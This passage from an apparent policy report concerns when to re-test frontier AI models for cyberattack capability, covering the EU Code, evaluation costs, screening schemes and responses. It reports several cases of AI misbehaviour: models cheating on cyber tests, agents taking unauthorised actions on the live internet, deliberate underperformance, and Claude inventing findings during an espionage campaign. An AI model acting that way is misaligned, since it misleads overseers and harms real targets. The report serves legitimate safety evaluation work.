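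The deadline is stricter for changes the company makes deliberately, which it can plan for, than for outside events. The company must finish the new assessment before offering a model it has changed. After an outside event, it should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the event.

A date supplements these events. For its most capable models, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Unlike Anthropic's Risk Reports, the update must follow from a full risk assessment, although the company may reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate. The six-month duty has three exceptions:

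- The model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as no riskier than another model that has already met certain conditions.

The first exception should rarely apply to a model that works with public tools, if those tools count as affordances. But a company that counts only its own changes might use the exception every six months. The date also stops applying to an older model once it is no longer among the company's most capable, leaving only the list of events. GPT-4 would have been in this position for much of its time in service if the Code had existed from the start.

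A list of events is useful only if someone looks for them, so the Code also requires monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include collecting user reports, offering rewards for finding faults, and watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Companies choose which methods are appropriate and do not have to watch any particular MCP registry. They must also normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators may be the first to discover what a new tool adds to the model's capabilities.

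A company that retests must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the Code defines as work to measure the full range of ability that people can probably get from the model. Repeating the March test in September with the same scaffold would not meet this standard if the public had a much better one by then.

The Code also calls for lighter tests between full assessments. Each company chooses the triggers, which may be based on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute, user access or affordances. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, so a company can use them to check an outside tool quickly.

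The Code had few legal consequences in its first year. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

### The rules compared

The table compares the dates and events that Anthropic and the EU have set.

| Rule | Interval | Events that require action | Who must act | Do third-party tools count? |
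|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | Six months of accumulated elicitation advances | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or a decision by the responsible officer | Anthropic | Yes, but only through the calendar |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery of significantly greater risk from an internal one | Anthropic | Not as a trigger, though the next report may discuss them |
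| EU Code, Model Report | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Material changes in tools, computing, use or integrations; incidents; doubts about the tests | Signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Yes, if they materially undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| EU Code, review of the company's safety framework | Twelve months | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, or that the company isn't following it | Signatories | Possibly, if they change the risks enough |

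Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI and Google have also signed the Code, so they have accepted its rule on additional tools regardless of what their own frameworks require.

American states have begun to legislate too. Williams and Freund mention that California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, which matches the shortest interval in Anthropic's policy. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing such risks. This requirement may do little to keep assessments current unless the frameworks specify useful dates and events for retesting.

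Three of the triggers in the table, the fourfold rise in effective compute and the two events in Anthropic's current policy, depend only on what a developer does with its own models. All three could fail to occur for years, even if outsiders greatly changed what an old model can do. The six-month intervals prompt a new assessment regardless of what outsiders have done, so the assessment can reflect their work without anyone monitoring it. Only the Code lists additional tools and integrations as reasons to act early.

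### How much can change in six months

Stein counted 36 times as many public tools in February 2026 as in January 2025. At that rate, the number of tools grows by a factor of

36^(6/13) ≈ 5.2

in six months. It grows about 2.3 times in three months and 27 times in a year. A company that tests in March and again in September would face a public collection about five times as large the second time.

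Having five times as many tools doesn't make the model five times as capable, since many of the new ones are copies, don't work or are irrelevant to dangerous tasks. The rest overlap in what they do, so an agent that needs to scan a network and already has one good scanner gains little from four more.

The best tool may improve slowly even as many new ones appear. If the usefulness of scanners follows a bell curve and each new one is an independent attempt, the best of 100 would on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical scanner. The best of 500 would be 3.0 standard deviations better, so having five times as many scanners would improve the best one by only half a standard deviation.

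Tools that work together could produce larger gains. When the number of tools grows fivefold, the number of possible pairs grows about 25-fold. Most pairs are useless, but OpenAI's chemistry tester needed only five ordinary tools to find purchasable substitutes for a drug. Nobody has measured how the number of public tools affects performance on dangerous tasks, so an assessor can't use the growth in tools to calculate how fast capabilities are growing.

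The growth in published tools makes it more likely that an important one will appear between two tests. Suppose the chance of a decisive tool appearing in the first six months is 10%, and that decisive tools remain a constant share of all those published. In the next six months, people would publish 5.2 times as many tools, and the chance would rise to 42%. Keeping it at 10% would require testing again after about two months. The share of decisive tools probably falls as copies accumulate, so these figures likely overstate the risk. Still, an interval that was cautious in 2025 may be too long by 2027, and a company that keeps it needs a better list of events that trigger a new test.

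### A schedule for Example-4

The developer of Example-4 can combine these ideas in a schedule with a latest date for retesting, a list of events and a quick screening test. The numbers below are invented, and another developer might reasonably choose different ones.

The latest date to test again is September 27, 2026, the earlier of two dates. It comes from a six-month rule, since the last test ended on March 27. The other date depends on the margin. If the model's true level is 5 tasks, the result expires in late January 2027 at the middle rate of gain. The developer needs two months to repeat the test and strengthen its safeguards, so it would have to start in late November.

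The events come from the assessment record, and each has a person responsible for noticing it.

| Event | Who watches for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a new snapshot, public fine-tuning or a new tool in its own product | Product manager | Full test before release |
| A public tool, scaffold or skill contradicts an assumption in the record | Assessor who follows the registries | Screening test within ten working days |
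| The price of tokens has halved since the last test | The same assessor | Screening test with the larger budget |
| Someone uses the model for an attack that the test suggested it couldn't carry out | Security team | Full test at once |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak | Safeguards team | Check the safeguards, with no new capability test |
| The testers replace their scoring program or the language model that sorts new tools | Head of testing | Score saved runs again, or sort rejected tools again |

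The last row concerns the testers' own equipment. SkillVetBench, a benchmark for agent skills, applies the same principle on a small scale by scoring a skill again when either the skill or the model that evaluates it changes. An unchanged skill's old score may be wrong because a better evaluator might detect something the earlier one missed. Likewise, the language model that sorted new servers in April may have excluded a dangerous one that its successor would identify.

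The screening test has to be small enough to run often. Example-4 failed 17 of its 20 tasks. The testers check the logs and choose eight of these, starting with any in which the agent failed at a step the new tool can perform. They add two tasks that the agent has already solved, to check that the setup works. The agent attempts each of the ten tasks five times, which takes half as many runs as the full test and no new elicitation work.

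Even with a useless tool, the agent may solve one of the eight tasks by luck. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving each task within the five attempts. A dangerous tool might raise that chance to 30%, which would add about five tasks to the score if it applied to all 17 failures. The testers can then compare two rules for raising an alarm.

| Rule | Chance of an alarm with a useless tool | Chance of an alarm with a dangerous tool |
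|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eight tasks solved | 34% | 94% |
| At least two of the eight tasks solved | 6% | 74% |

The second rule would miss a quarter of dangerous tools, and the first would often start an unnecessary full test. The developer therefore uses both. Two or more successes lead immediately to a full test. After a single success, the testers try the other nine failed tasks before deciding whether to run one. The screening test can still miss a tool that helps only with attacks the 20 tasks don't cover, which is one reason to keep the September date.

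In June the volunteer publishes the network scanner. The testers run the screening test with the original budget of 2 million tokens, and the agent solves none of the eight tasks. They record the result and add the scanner to the standard equipment for later tests.

That precaution matters in August, when the price of tokens falls by 90%. The testers screen the model again with 20 million tokens and the scanner, because the scanner helps the agent more when the budget is larger. This time the agent solves one of the eight tasks, and then one of the other nine. The estimated score is now 5, still well below the threshold of 10, so the developer keeps to the planned date.

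The full test in September includes every tool the assessor has flagged since March and new elicitation work. It confirms a score of 5. At the rate of gain since March, that leaves 15 months of margin. The six-month rule again gives the earlier date, so the next test is due in late March 2027.

The developer plans to release a new snapshot in October. The September result doesn't cover it, so the developer runs a full test before the release. The September result, the March date and the list of events still apply for the customers who keep using the old snapshot.

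## Running the tests again in time

To keep to the Example-4 schedule, testers need available staff, computing power, access to the model and a safe place to run it, and any of these can run short. Re-testing in stages helps, because the early stages use fewer resources and show which models need the later, more demanding ones.

### Three stages

| Stage | What the testers do | Time | Choice at the end |
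|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Run a small fixed set of tasks in the new configuration, with no new elicitation | Days | If the score hasn't moved, record the result and stop; if it has, start a short elicitation effort |
| Short elicitation effort | Repair obvious faults, adapt the scaffold to the new tool and run all the automated tasks | One to two weeks | If the score is well below the threshold, set a new expiry date; if it is close or above, start a full assessment |
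| Full assessment | Bring in experts and, if necessary, run trials with human participants | Several weeks, or months with human trials | Renew the result or apply stronger safeguards |

These times are rough estimates based partly on the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes how developers test new models. Comparing a new model with one that developers already consider safe takes days because most of the tests run automatically. Testing for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need investigation. The Forum gives no duration for trials in which people attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack, but calls them "extremely resource intensive". The report's examples include tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so automation may have shortened the quicker assessments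 since then.

A full test in the Example-4 schedule consists of the short elicitation effort and the full assessment. Separating them lets the developer stop after the first. Example-4 scored 5 in September, so the developer didn't need to hire experts. If it had scored 9, the developer could have hired professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, to work with the agent as an attacker might.

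Screening depends on choosing the right tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agent runs had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and left the ranking of agents almost unchanged. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially for scaffolds whose runs had not been used to choose the tasks. On one test of web browsing, the predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

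A capability threshold depends on the actual score, and Ndzomga advises against using a reduced test to determine it. Screening with such a test can therefore suggest that a new tool has improved Example-4, but it can't establish that the model still solves fewer than 10 of the 20 tasks.

Ndzomga's filter also discards the tasks that almost every agent fails. These tasks are little help in judging which of two agents is better, and rankings based only on the hardest tasks were the worst. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, the first success on such a task may be the most important result. That is why eight of the ten tasks in Example-4's screening test are ones the model failed before.

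### False alarms and missed changes

Before spending two weeks on elicitation, the testers should read the log of every new success, because the agent may have cheated. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI found that all five leading models it tested for cyberattack skills that summer tried to cheat. A tool that gives the agent internet access can make cheating easier, for instance by letting it find a published solution to the exercise. An attacker can look things up too, so the testers should check whether the shortcut would work against a real target and, if it would, treat the alarm as genuine.

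They should also run the old configuration again at the same time. If its score has risen as well, the new tool isn't the cause. The developer may have changed the model or the scoring program, or the tasks may be faulty. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mentions a customer-service test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original tasks. Running a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing and exposes this kind of error.

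A score that doesn't change when a tool is added can also be misleading, so the most basic check is whether the agent called the tool and got a usable reply. Hugging Face reports that agents almost never finished a run on two science benchmarks without a failed tool call. If a new scanner crashed in every run, a score of zero doesn't show what a working scanner would add.

Other signs of a missed change are:

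- **Many runs stopped at the token limit.** AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones.
- **The old configuration was already near the maximum score.** Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that this was becoming a problem for cyberattack tests.
- **The score fell sharply.** A broken setup can cause this, and so can a model that deliberately underperforms. Frontier Model Forum recommends further testing after unexpectedly low results from models in training, and the same precaution makes sense here.
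- **The testers used only one model.** An attacker could have one model plan and another carry out the plan, if each is weak where the other is strong.

### The time that outside testers get

Developers often ask outside organisations to test a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU Code's figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations with the much shorter periods given in practice. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

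Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs. These evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with basic prompts and public benchmarks, but they may underestimate what the model can do. This conclusion comes from a review of published practice, so it doesn't show how much more the same teams would have found with extra time.

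AISI's staff improved a scaffold substantially in two weeks, but they had practice tasks and time set aside for the work. A team re-testing a model can start from a similar position if the original testers kept their scaffold, tasks and logs, which is a good reason to keep them.

Testing a model that is already on sale also doesn't delay a launch, so an outside team could reasonably ask for the full 20 days. The team would still need the developer's help, because the public version's safeguards can hide some of the model's ability and its usage limits may prevent the testers from completing enough runs.

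That help is often voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If AISI doesn't test a model at release, it will have no result of its own to compare with a later test.

### What the runs cost

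An agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task, so testing agents costs far more than asking a model a list of questions. Ndzomga collected the prices of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Each figure below is the cost of one agent attempting every task once.

| Test | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
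| GAIA (general assistant work) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repairs) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Other tests are more expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 to run one leading model on a test of software repairs that involve images. According to Hugging Face, PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

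Repeating each task multiplies the bill. The leaderboard's first 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and eight runs of everything would have cost roughly $320,000. Those runs used 2.5 billion tokens, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports, or about $16 per million. At that price, Example-4's full test in March would have cost up to

20 tasks × 5 attempts × 2 million tokens × $16 per million = $3,200.

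In September the testers allow 20 million tokens per attempt, but the price per token has fallen by 90%, so the maximum cost is still $3,200. If testers set the token limit by what an attacker can afford, the test therefore costs about the same each time. It may take much longer, though, because an agent working at the same speed needs ten times as long to use ten times as many tokens.

These sums are small for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model, but they can stop outsiders from testing. The leaderboard's organisers have paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed the leaderboard's data on 54 models and 13 scaffolds and found many combinations missing because of the expense. An assessor who wants to know what a new scaffold adds to an old model often won't find a public result.

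### When testing has to stop

On July 28, 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in a cyberattack test had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. It stopped all related tests at that point and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, counted such actions in 10 of 122 runs and found no evidence that they caused harm.

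The pause lasted about two months. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity that week. Several of its teams had set up real-time monitoring of tests, restricted internet access, and reviewed how they design tests and test environments.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common in this kind of testing, and AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models. That judgement went out of date as models improved, even though the internet access hadn't changed, and AISI acknowledged that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough.

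Re-testing with new tools can raise this risk, because a new tool may give the agent access to something outside the laboratory. Example-4 worked from saved web pages in March. A test with live pages would be more realistic but more dangerous, while a test without them might miss the change that prompted the re-test. The testers can run the screening on saved pages first, then allow particular websites for tasks where the logs show the agent looking for something it couldn't reach.

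According to Reuters, Anthropic also paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude models accessed the internet and other systems during evaluations. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment run by a third party. It briefly halted its internal tests as well, and had resumed outside testing by August 31. Its pause overlapped with AISI's, so having a second organisation take over wouldn't always keep testing going, because both may stop at once if their methods have the same weakness.

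### New models compete for the same testers

The company Gray Swan tests models for harmful capabilities and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists five new models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI with dates between November 10 and 18, 2026. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, counted one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, or about one every 12 days. If each received a four-week assessment, two or three assessments of Google's models alone would be under way at any time.

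Gray Swan says it runs "each new release" on its benchmarks, but doesn't mention a schedule for retesting older models. Its 78 reports, one for each model, can include later results, and each chart has its own measurement date, so readers can check how old a result is. Many of the benchmarks measure whether safeguards hold or how an agent behaves, so repeating those wouldn't show what a new scanner or laboratory connection adds to a model's ability.

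AISI made a similar choice in its first year, when it focused on systems likely to match or exceed the best available. This makes sense if the newest model is the most dangerous one. But it leaves the developer as the only organisation likely to re-test an older model, and the developer's testers are also busy with new releases.

### A yearly budget

Suppose Example-4's developer has ten testers who each work 44 weeks a year, or 440 staff weeks in total. It releases eight models a year and spends 30 staff weeks assessing each, or 240 in total. Maintaining the test environments, writing reports and watching the registries take another 80. That leaves 120 staff weeks for re-testing.

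The company also has five older models in service. Its assessor flags 40 tools a year that contradict an assumption in the records, and each needs screening with all five models. One screening test in ten leads to a short elicitation effort, and a quarter of those lead to a full assessment. Each older model is also due for a complete test every six months. All these numbers are invented.

| Re-testing work | Number per year | Staff weeks each | Total staff weeks |
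|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tests | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Short elicitation efforts | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Full assessments after an alarm | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Scheduled tests (elicitation and full assessment) | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| All re-testing | | | 480 |

The developer has 120 staff weeks for work that would take 480. If it tried to keep to its six-month dates, it could complete five of the ten scheduled tests and screen no tools. It would do better to spend 60 staff weeks screening everything and the other 60 on the models closest to a threshold. The second 60 weeks would be enough for ten elicitation efforts and one full assessment, but the developer would miss its scheduled dates.

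A two-month pause like AISI's could take up to 80 staff weeks if the whole team worked on security. Since new models would still need testing, most of those weeks would probably come out of the 120 for re-testing.

Each older model accounts for 96 staff weeks of re-testing, so keeping a sixth in service would add nearly as much work as the team can currently do for all five. The developer could avoid some screening by trying each tool on its strongest older model first, although SkillAudit's results suggest that weaker models sometimes gain more.

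### How far automation helps

Software already does much of the routine work. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. AISI has released a free program, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper on this approach, reports results for an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. Across nine trials, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts without changing the overall conclusions. It stops less readily for weak models, for which a rare success matters most.

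*EarlyEval* presents a more aggressive method that predicts from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed. On three benchmarks, it saved many steps and preserved the agents' overall success rates and rankings. Testers should be careful with it on dangerous tasks, because agents in *EdgeBench* sometimes made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. A predictor trained on earlier agents could stop a run shortly before the agent succeeds in a way no earlier agent had.

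Reading the logs is harder to automate. AISI's Transect, another free program, helps evaluators follow an agent's work and find the parts that need a closer look. Evaluators still check their interpretation against the transcript.

Suppose automation cuts the staff time needed for screening by 80%, for elicitation by 50%, and for full assessments and new releases by 20%. The developer then has more staff time available for re-testing, and the re-testing takes less staff time to do.

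| Situation | Staff weeks available | Staff weeks needed | Share of re-testing done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation, 8 releases a year | 120 | 480 | 25% |
| More automation, 8 releases | 168 | 312 | 54% |
| More automation, 8 releases, twice as many relevant tools | 168 | 444 | 38% |
| More automation, 12 releases | 72 | 312 | 23% |

Automation doubles the share of re-testing that gets done, but adding four releases a year more than cancels that gain. The estimate in the last row is probably optimistic, because more releases usually leave more older models in service. Screening has the largest cut, at four-fifths, but this saves only 48 staff weeks because screening already took little staff time. Most of the remaining work involves experts.

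Experts have to decide what a score means outside the test. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts of an assessment because it requires judging how much ability would give an attacker real help. Human trials also take as long as the participants need. If a novice takes eight weeks to learn a laboratory procedure, using more computers won't shorten the trial. The Forum suggests running such trials periodically and applying the results to representative models. This spreads the cost over several models, but a tool released after one trial won't be tested with human participants until the next.

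## Acting between tests and when a result no longer holds

The developer in the yearly budget example could do only a quarter of the re-testing it needed. For many tools, it would know that an assumption in its records had failed but not how much the tool added to the model's capabilities. It can still act before re-testing, and it will have to act if a later test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Much the same measures are available in both cases, but before a re-test they should be quick to apply and easy to undo, while after a bad result they may have to stay for as long as the model is in service.

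### What the model's developer can do

The mildest measure is to watch for the kind of use the new tool might allow. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers for Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connectors. The company can therefore examine the output of even an unpublished MCP server. The developer of Example-4, the invented model, could search its logs for the volunteer's scanner to find out which customers have connected it.

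The developer can also limit accounts. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its strongest cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes a set level. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend one user, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. A developer that wants to restrict only a new tool's users therefore needs these identifiers beforehand.

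Attackers can get around account limits by using someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A developer can easily limit tools only inside its own product, where it can remove a connector or switch off a browser. OpenAI vets customers who want its less restricted cybersecurity models, but points out that approval doesn't configure a customer's tools. It advises customers to check each proposed tool call against the work they have permission to do, pass risky calls to a person, and block sensitive actions if the check stops working. This protects an honest security firm from its own agent's mistakes, but an attacker would leave the check out, so an assessor shouldn't count it as a barrier to misuse.

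Routing sends risky requests to a less capable model. Claude Opus 5, for example, passes requests for attack code or help breaking into networks to Opus 4.8. A developer can route a whole subject at first and narrow the restriction later, as Anthropic did with biology. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model, including harmless ones, such as those from patients trying to understand a laboratory result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

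Routing requests to an older model helps only if that model is still weaker when it has the new tool. SkillAudit and OSWorld-MCP both found that weaker models often gained more from additions. If Example-4 solves 11 tasks with a new scaffold and its predecessor solves 9, routing to the predecessor reduces the number of solvable tasks by only two. The testers should therefore screen the older model with the same tool before relying on it.

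The strongest measure is to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows how quickly a company can do this. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

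The government acted on a report that researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, not on a new capability test. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 had done in that report. Withdrawing a model removes only the abilities people can't get elsewhere, so the developer should check what competing models can do with the same tool. Withdrawal is also harder once customers have built products on a model, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

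### A response for Example-4

Suppose that in November 2026 the start-up releases its scaffold for ten copies of a model. In the screening test, Example-4 solves three of the eight tasks it had failed, so it needs a full test. The developer can tighten its restrictions as the evidence comes in. All the figures are invented.

| Time | What the developer learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Three failed tasks are now solvable | Starts the full test and searches its logs for the scaffold |
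| Day 5 | 200 accounts use the scaffold, and the older Example-3 gains little from it | Routes those accounts' network-attack requests to Example-3 |
| Week 2 | Example-4 solves 9 of 20 tasks after a short elicitation effort | Routes such requests from all accounts except vetted security firms |
| Week 6 | Example-4 solves 11 of 20 tasks in the full assessment | Keeps the routing if tests show that it works, or withdraws the model |

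If the full assessment had given a score of 6, the developer could have lifted the restrictions. With a score of 11, it also has to tell customers and outside evaluators that its September result doesn't cover agents using this scaffold.

The developer should then search its logs from the day the start-up released the scaffold to the day the new test ended. The old result stopped being a safe guide once the scaffold was released, and somebody may have used the scaffold for an attack during that period. The search will miss customers whose contracts prevent the developer from keeping their data.

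### The espionage campaign of 2025

Monitoring can also reveal a dangerous combination before anyone requests a test. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

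Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The group built the software that connected them to Claude through MCP servers and divided the attack into small tasks. Anyone watching public registries could have found the security programs, but not learned that this group had connected them to a coding agent.

Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be testing their clients' defences. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but doesn't explain which signals revealed it. By then the deception had worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

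Anthropic does not say whether its testers had tried a similar set of tools, so the case doesn't prove that a capability test missed the danger. The company had expected such abilities to develop, but was struck by how quickly they did so at scale. Monitoring also showed the combination working against real organisations, which no simulated network could show.

In the same case, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. A scaffold that tried each password automatically might remove part of that weakness, and testers could add one and measure the difference.

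A year later, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working the same way. Public attack frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding. When monitoring uncovers a private combination, amateurs may therefore soon be able to download something like it.

Nearly all the misuse in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the stronger Fable or Mythos models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic attributes the lack of malicious cyber activity on the stronger models to their safeguards, but Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months covered. Even so, the finding is a good reason for developers to keep monitoring models that are no longer their best.

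### What tool publishers and registries can do

Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude, whereas a company that hosts a tool on its own servers can see calls from agents built on any model, including open-weight ones. The company can also require an account, limit how often a customer uses the tool or remove a dangerous function, and the change reaches every user at once. About half the servers in the official MCP registry are hosted this way.

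A publisher has much less control over software that people install themselves. It can stop distributing the program or change the next version, but existing copies keep working. Removing a server from a registry makes it harder for casual users to find but doesn't stop anyone who already has it.

Reviewing tools carefully before listing them would be slow, because a reviewer would have to run each server and look for ways it could help attack other people. Even then, the operator of a hosted server could change it after approval.

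Stein argues that tools with a narrow purpose are easier to govern. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and danger, so a publisher could cap the amount or require a person's approval. A browser tool is harder to govern because it might download either a necessary file or malware. Banning it would prevent much useful work, and requiring a person to approve every click would make the agent nearly useless. Stein suggests basing permission on what the agent is doing at the time, with human authentication for large payments or legal registrations.

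### Watching payment tools with the Bank of England

AISI and the Bank of England have worked together to monitor tools, using Stein's data on MCP servers to look for early signs that agents are starting to make payments. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

A central bank has reasons to care about this trend even if no single payment is dangerous. Many agents run on the same few models, so they might react to news the same way and withdraw money at the same time. Stein also found that developers were building tools for direct cryptocurrency payments, which are often hard to reverse and get less regulatory oversight.

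The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* sets out a plan to track AI through a regular survey of financial firms, a consortium and information from supervisors. Surveys can give precise answers about particular firms, but Stein estimates that they lag new tools by months or a year. A count of public servers can help the Bank decide sooner which firms to question and what to ask them.

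Payment servers multiplied by about 34 in 13 months, while public tools of all kinds multiplied by 36. One figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but they don't suggest that developers were turning to payments faster than to everything else. By February 2026, payment servers made up about 8% of Stein's collection.

The count also can't show whether an agent has paid anybody, because it covers published software, not the number or value of payments. It leaves out private tools. A language model classified the servers, and six people who checked its labels agreed with them 83% of the time. The model labeled servers with too little documentation as unable to pay.

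General-purpose tools are a larger gap. Stein's instructions to the model give the example of a server that can run any command on a computer. The server gets a payment score of zero because payments aren't its focus, although an agent could use it to run a payment program. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the study, so a count of specialised payment tools may miss a growing share of what agents can do. Stein suggests also tracking published skills, which describe what task an agent uses a general tool for.

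Knowing about these tools doesn't give an authority the power to restrict them. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, discusses several possible rules:

- Owners would have to register any digital wallet that an agent controls.
- Agents could make payments only for certain purposes or up to a certain value.
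- Payment firms would flag unusual activity by agents and refer it to someone with the power to act.
- Authorities would prepare in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

The post calls this approach "reversible unhobbling", which means giving agents tools that someone can later take back. It suits ordinary payments because they pass through firms that can refuse a transfer. It suits cryptocurrency less well, since an agent with the key to a wallet can pay without a bank's approval. It would hardly work for a network scanner that people run on their own machines.

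Authorities can also collect and publish incident reports. AISI, for example, published an account of the incident that halted its cyber tests in July 2026. The account, summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists five possible contributing factors that other testing teams can check their own arrangements against. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents involving their models only days earlier, and some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. An authority that received the logs could settle such doubts and notice when the same new tool appeared in incidents at several companies.

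### How long a restriction on closed models lasts

None of the developer's measures works reliably on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Restricting a closed model therefore helps most before an open-weight one becomes equally capable.

In July 2026, AISI estimated this period for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran models on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

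The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from January to September 2025. It is counted from the closed model's release, but a restriction prompted by a new tool may start much later. The table shows how much of the lag is then left, assuming that the closed model was among the best when it came out and that the tool helps both models equally.

| Restriction begins | Time left if the lag is 4 months | Time left if the lag is 7 months | Time left if the lag is 10 months |
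|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| 6 months after release | None | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months after release | None | None | None |

If a developer discovers the danger at its first six-month test, restricting the model may gain only a month, and restricting a model more than a year old may gain nothing. The restriction can still inconvenience attackers who have built their software around the closed model, but they would not pay more after switching to an open one. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

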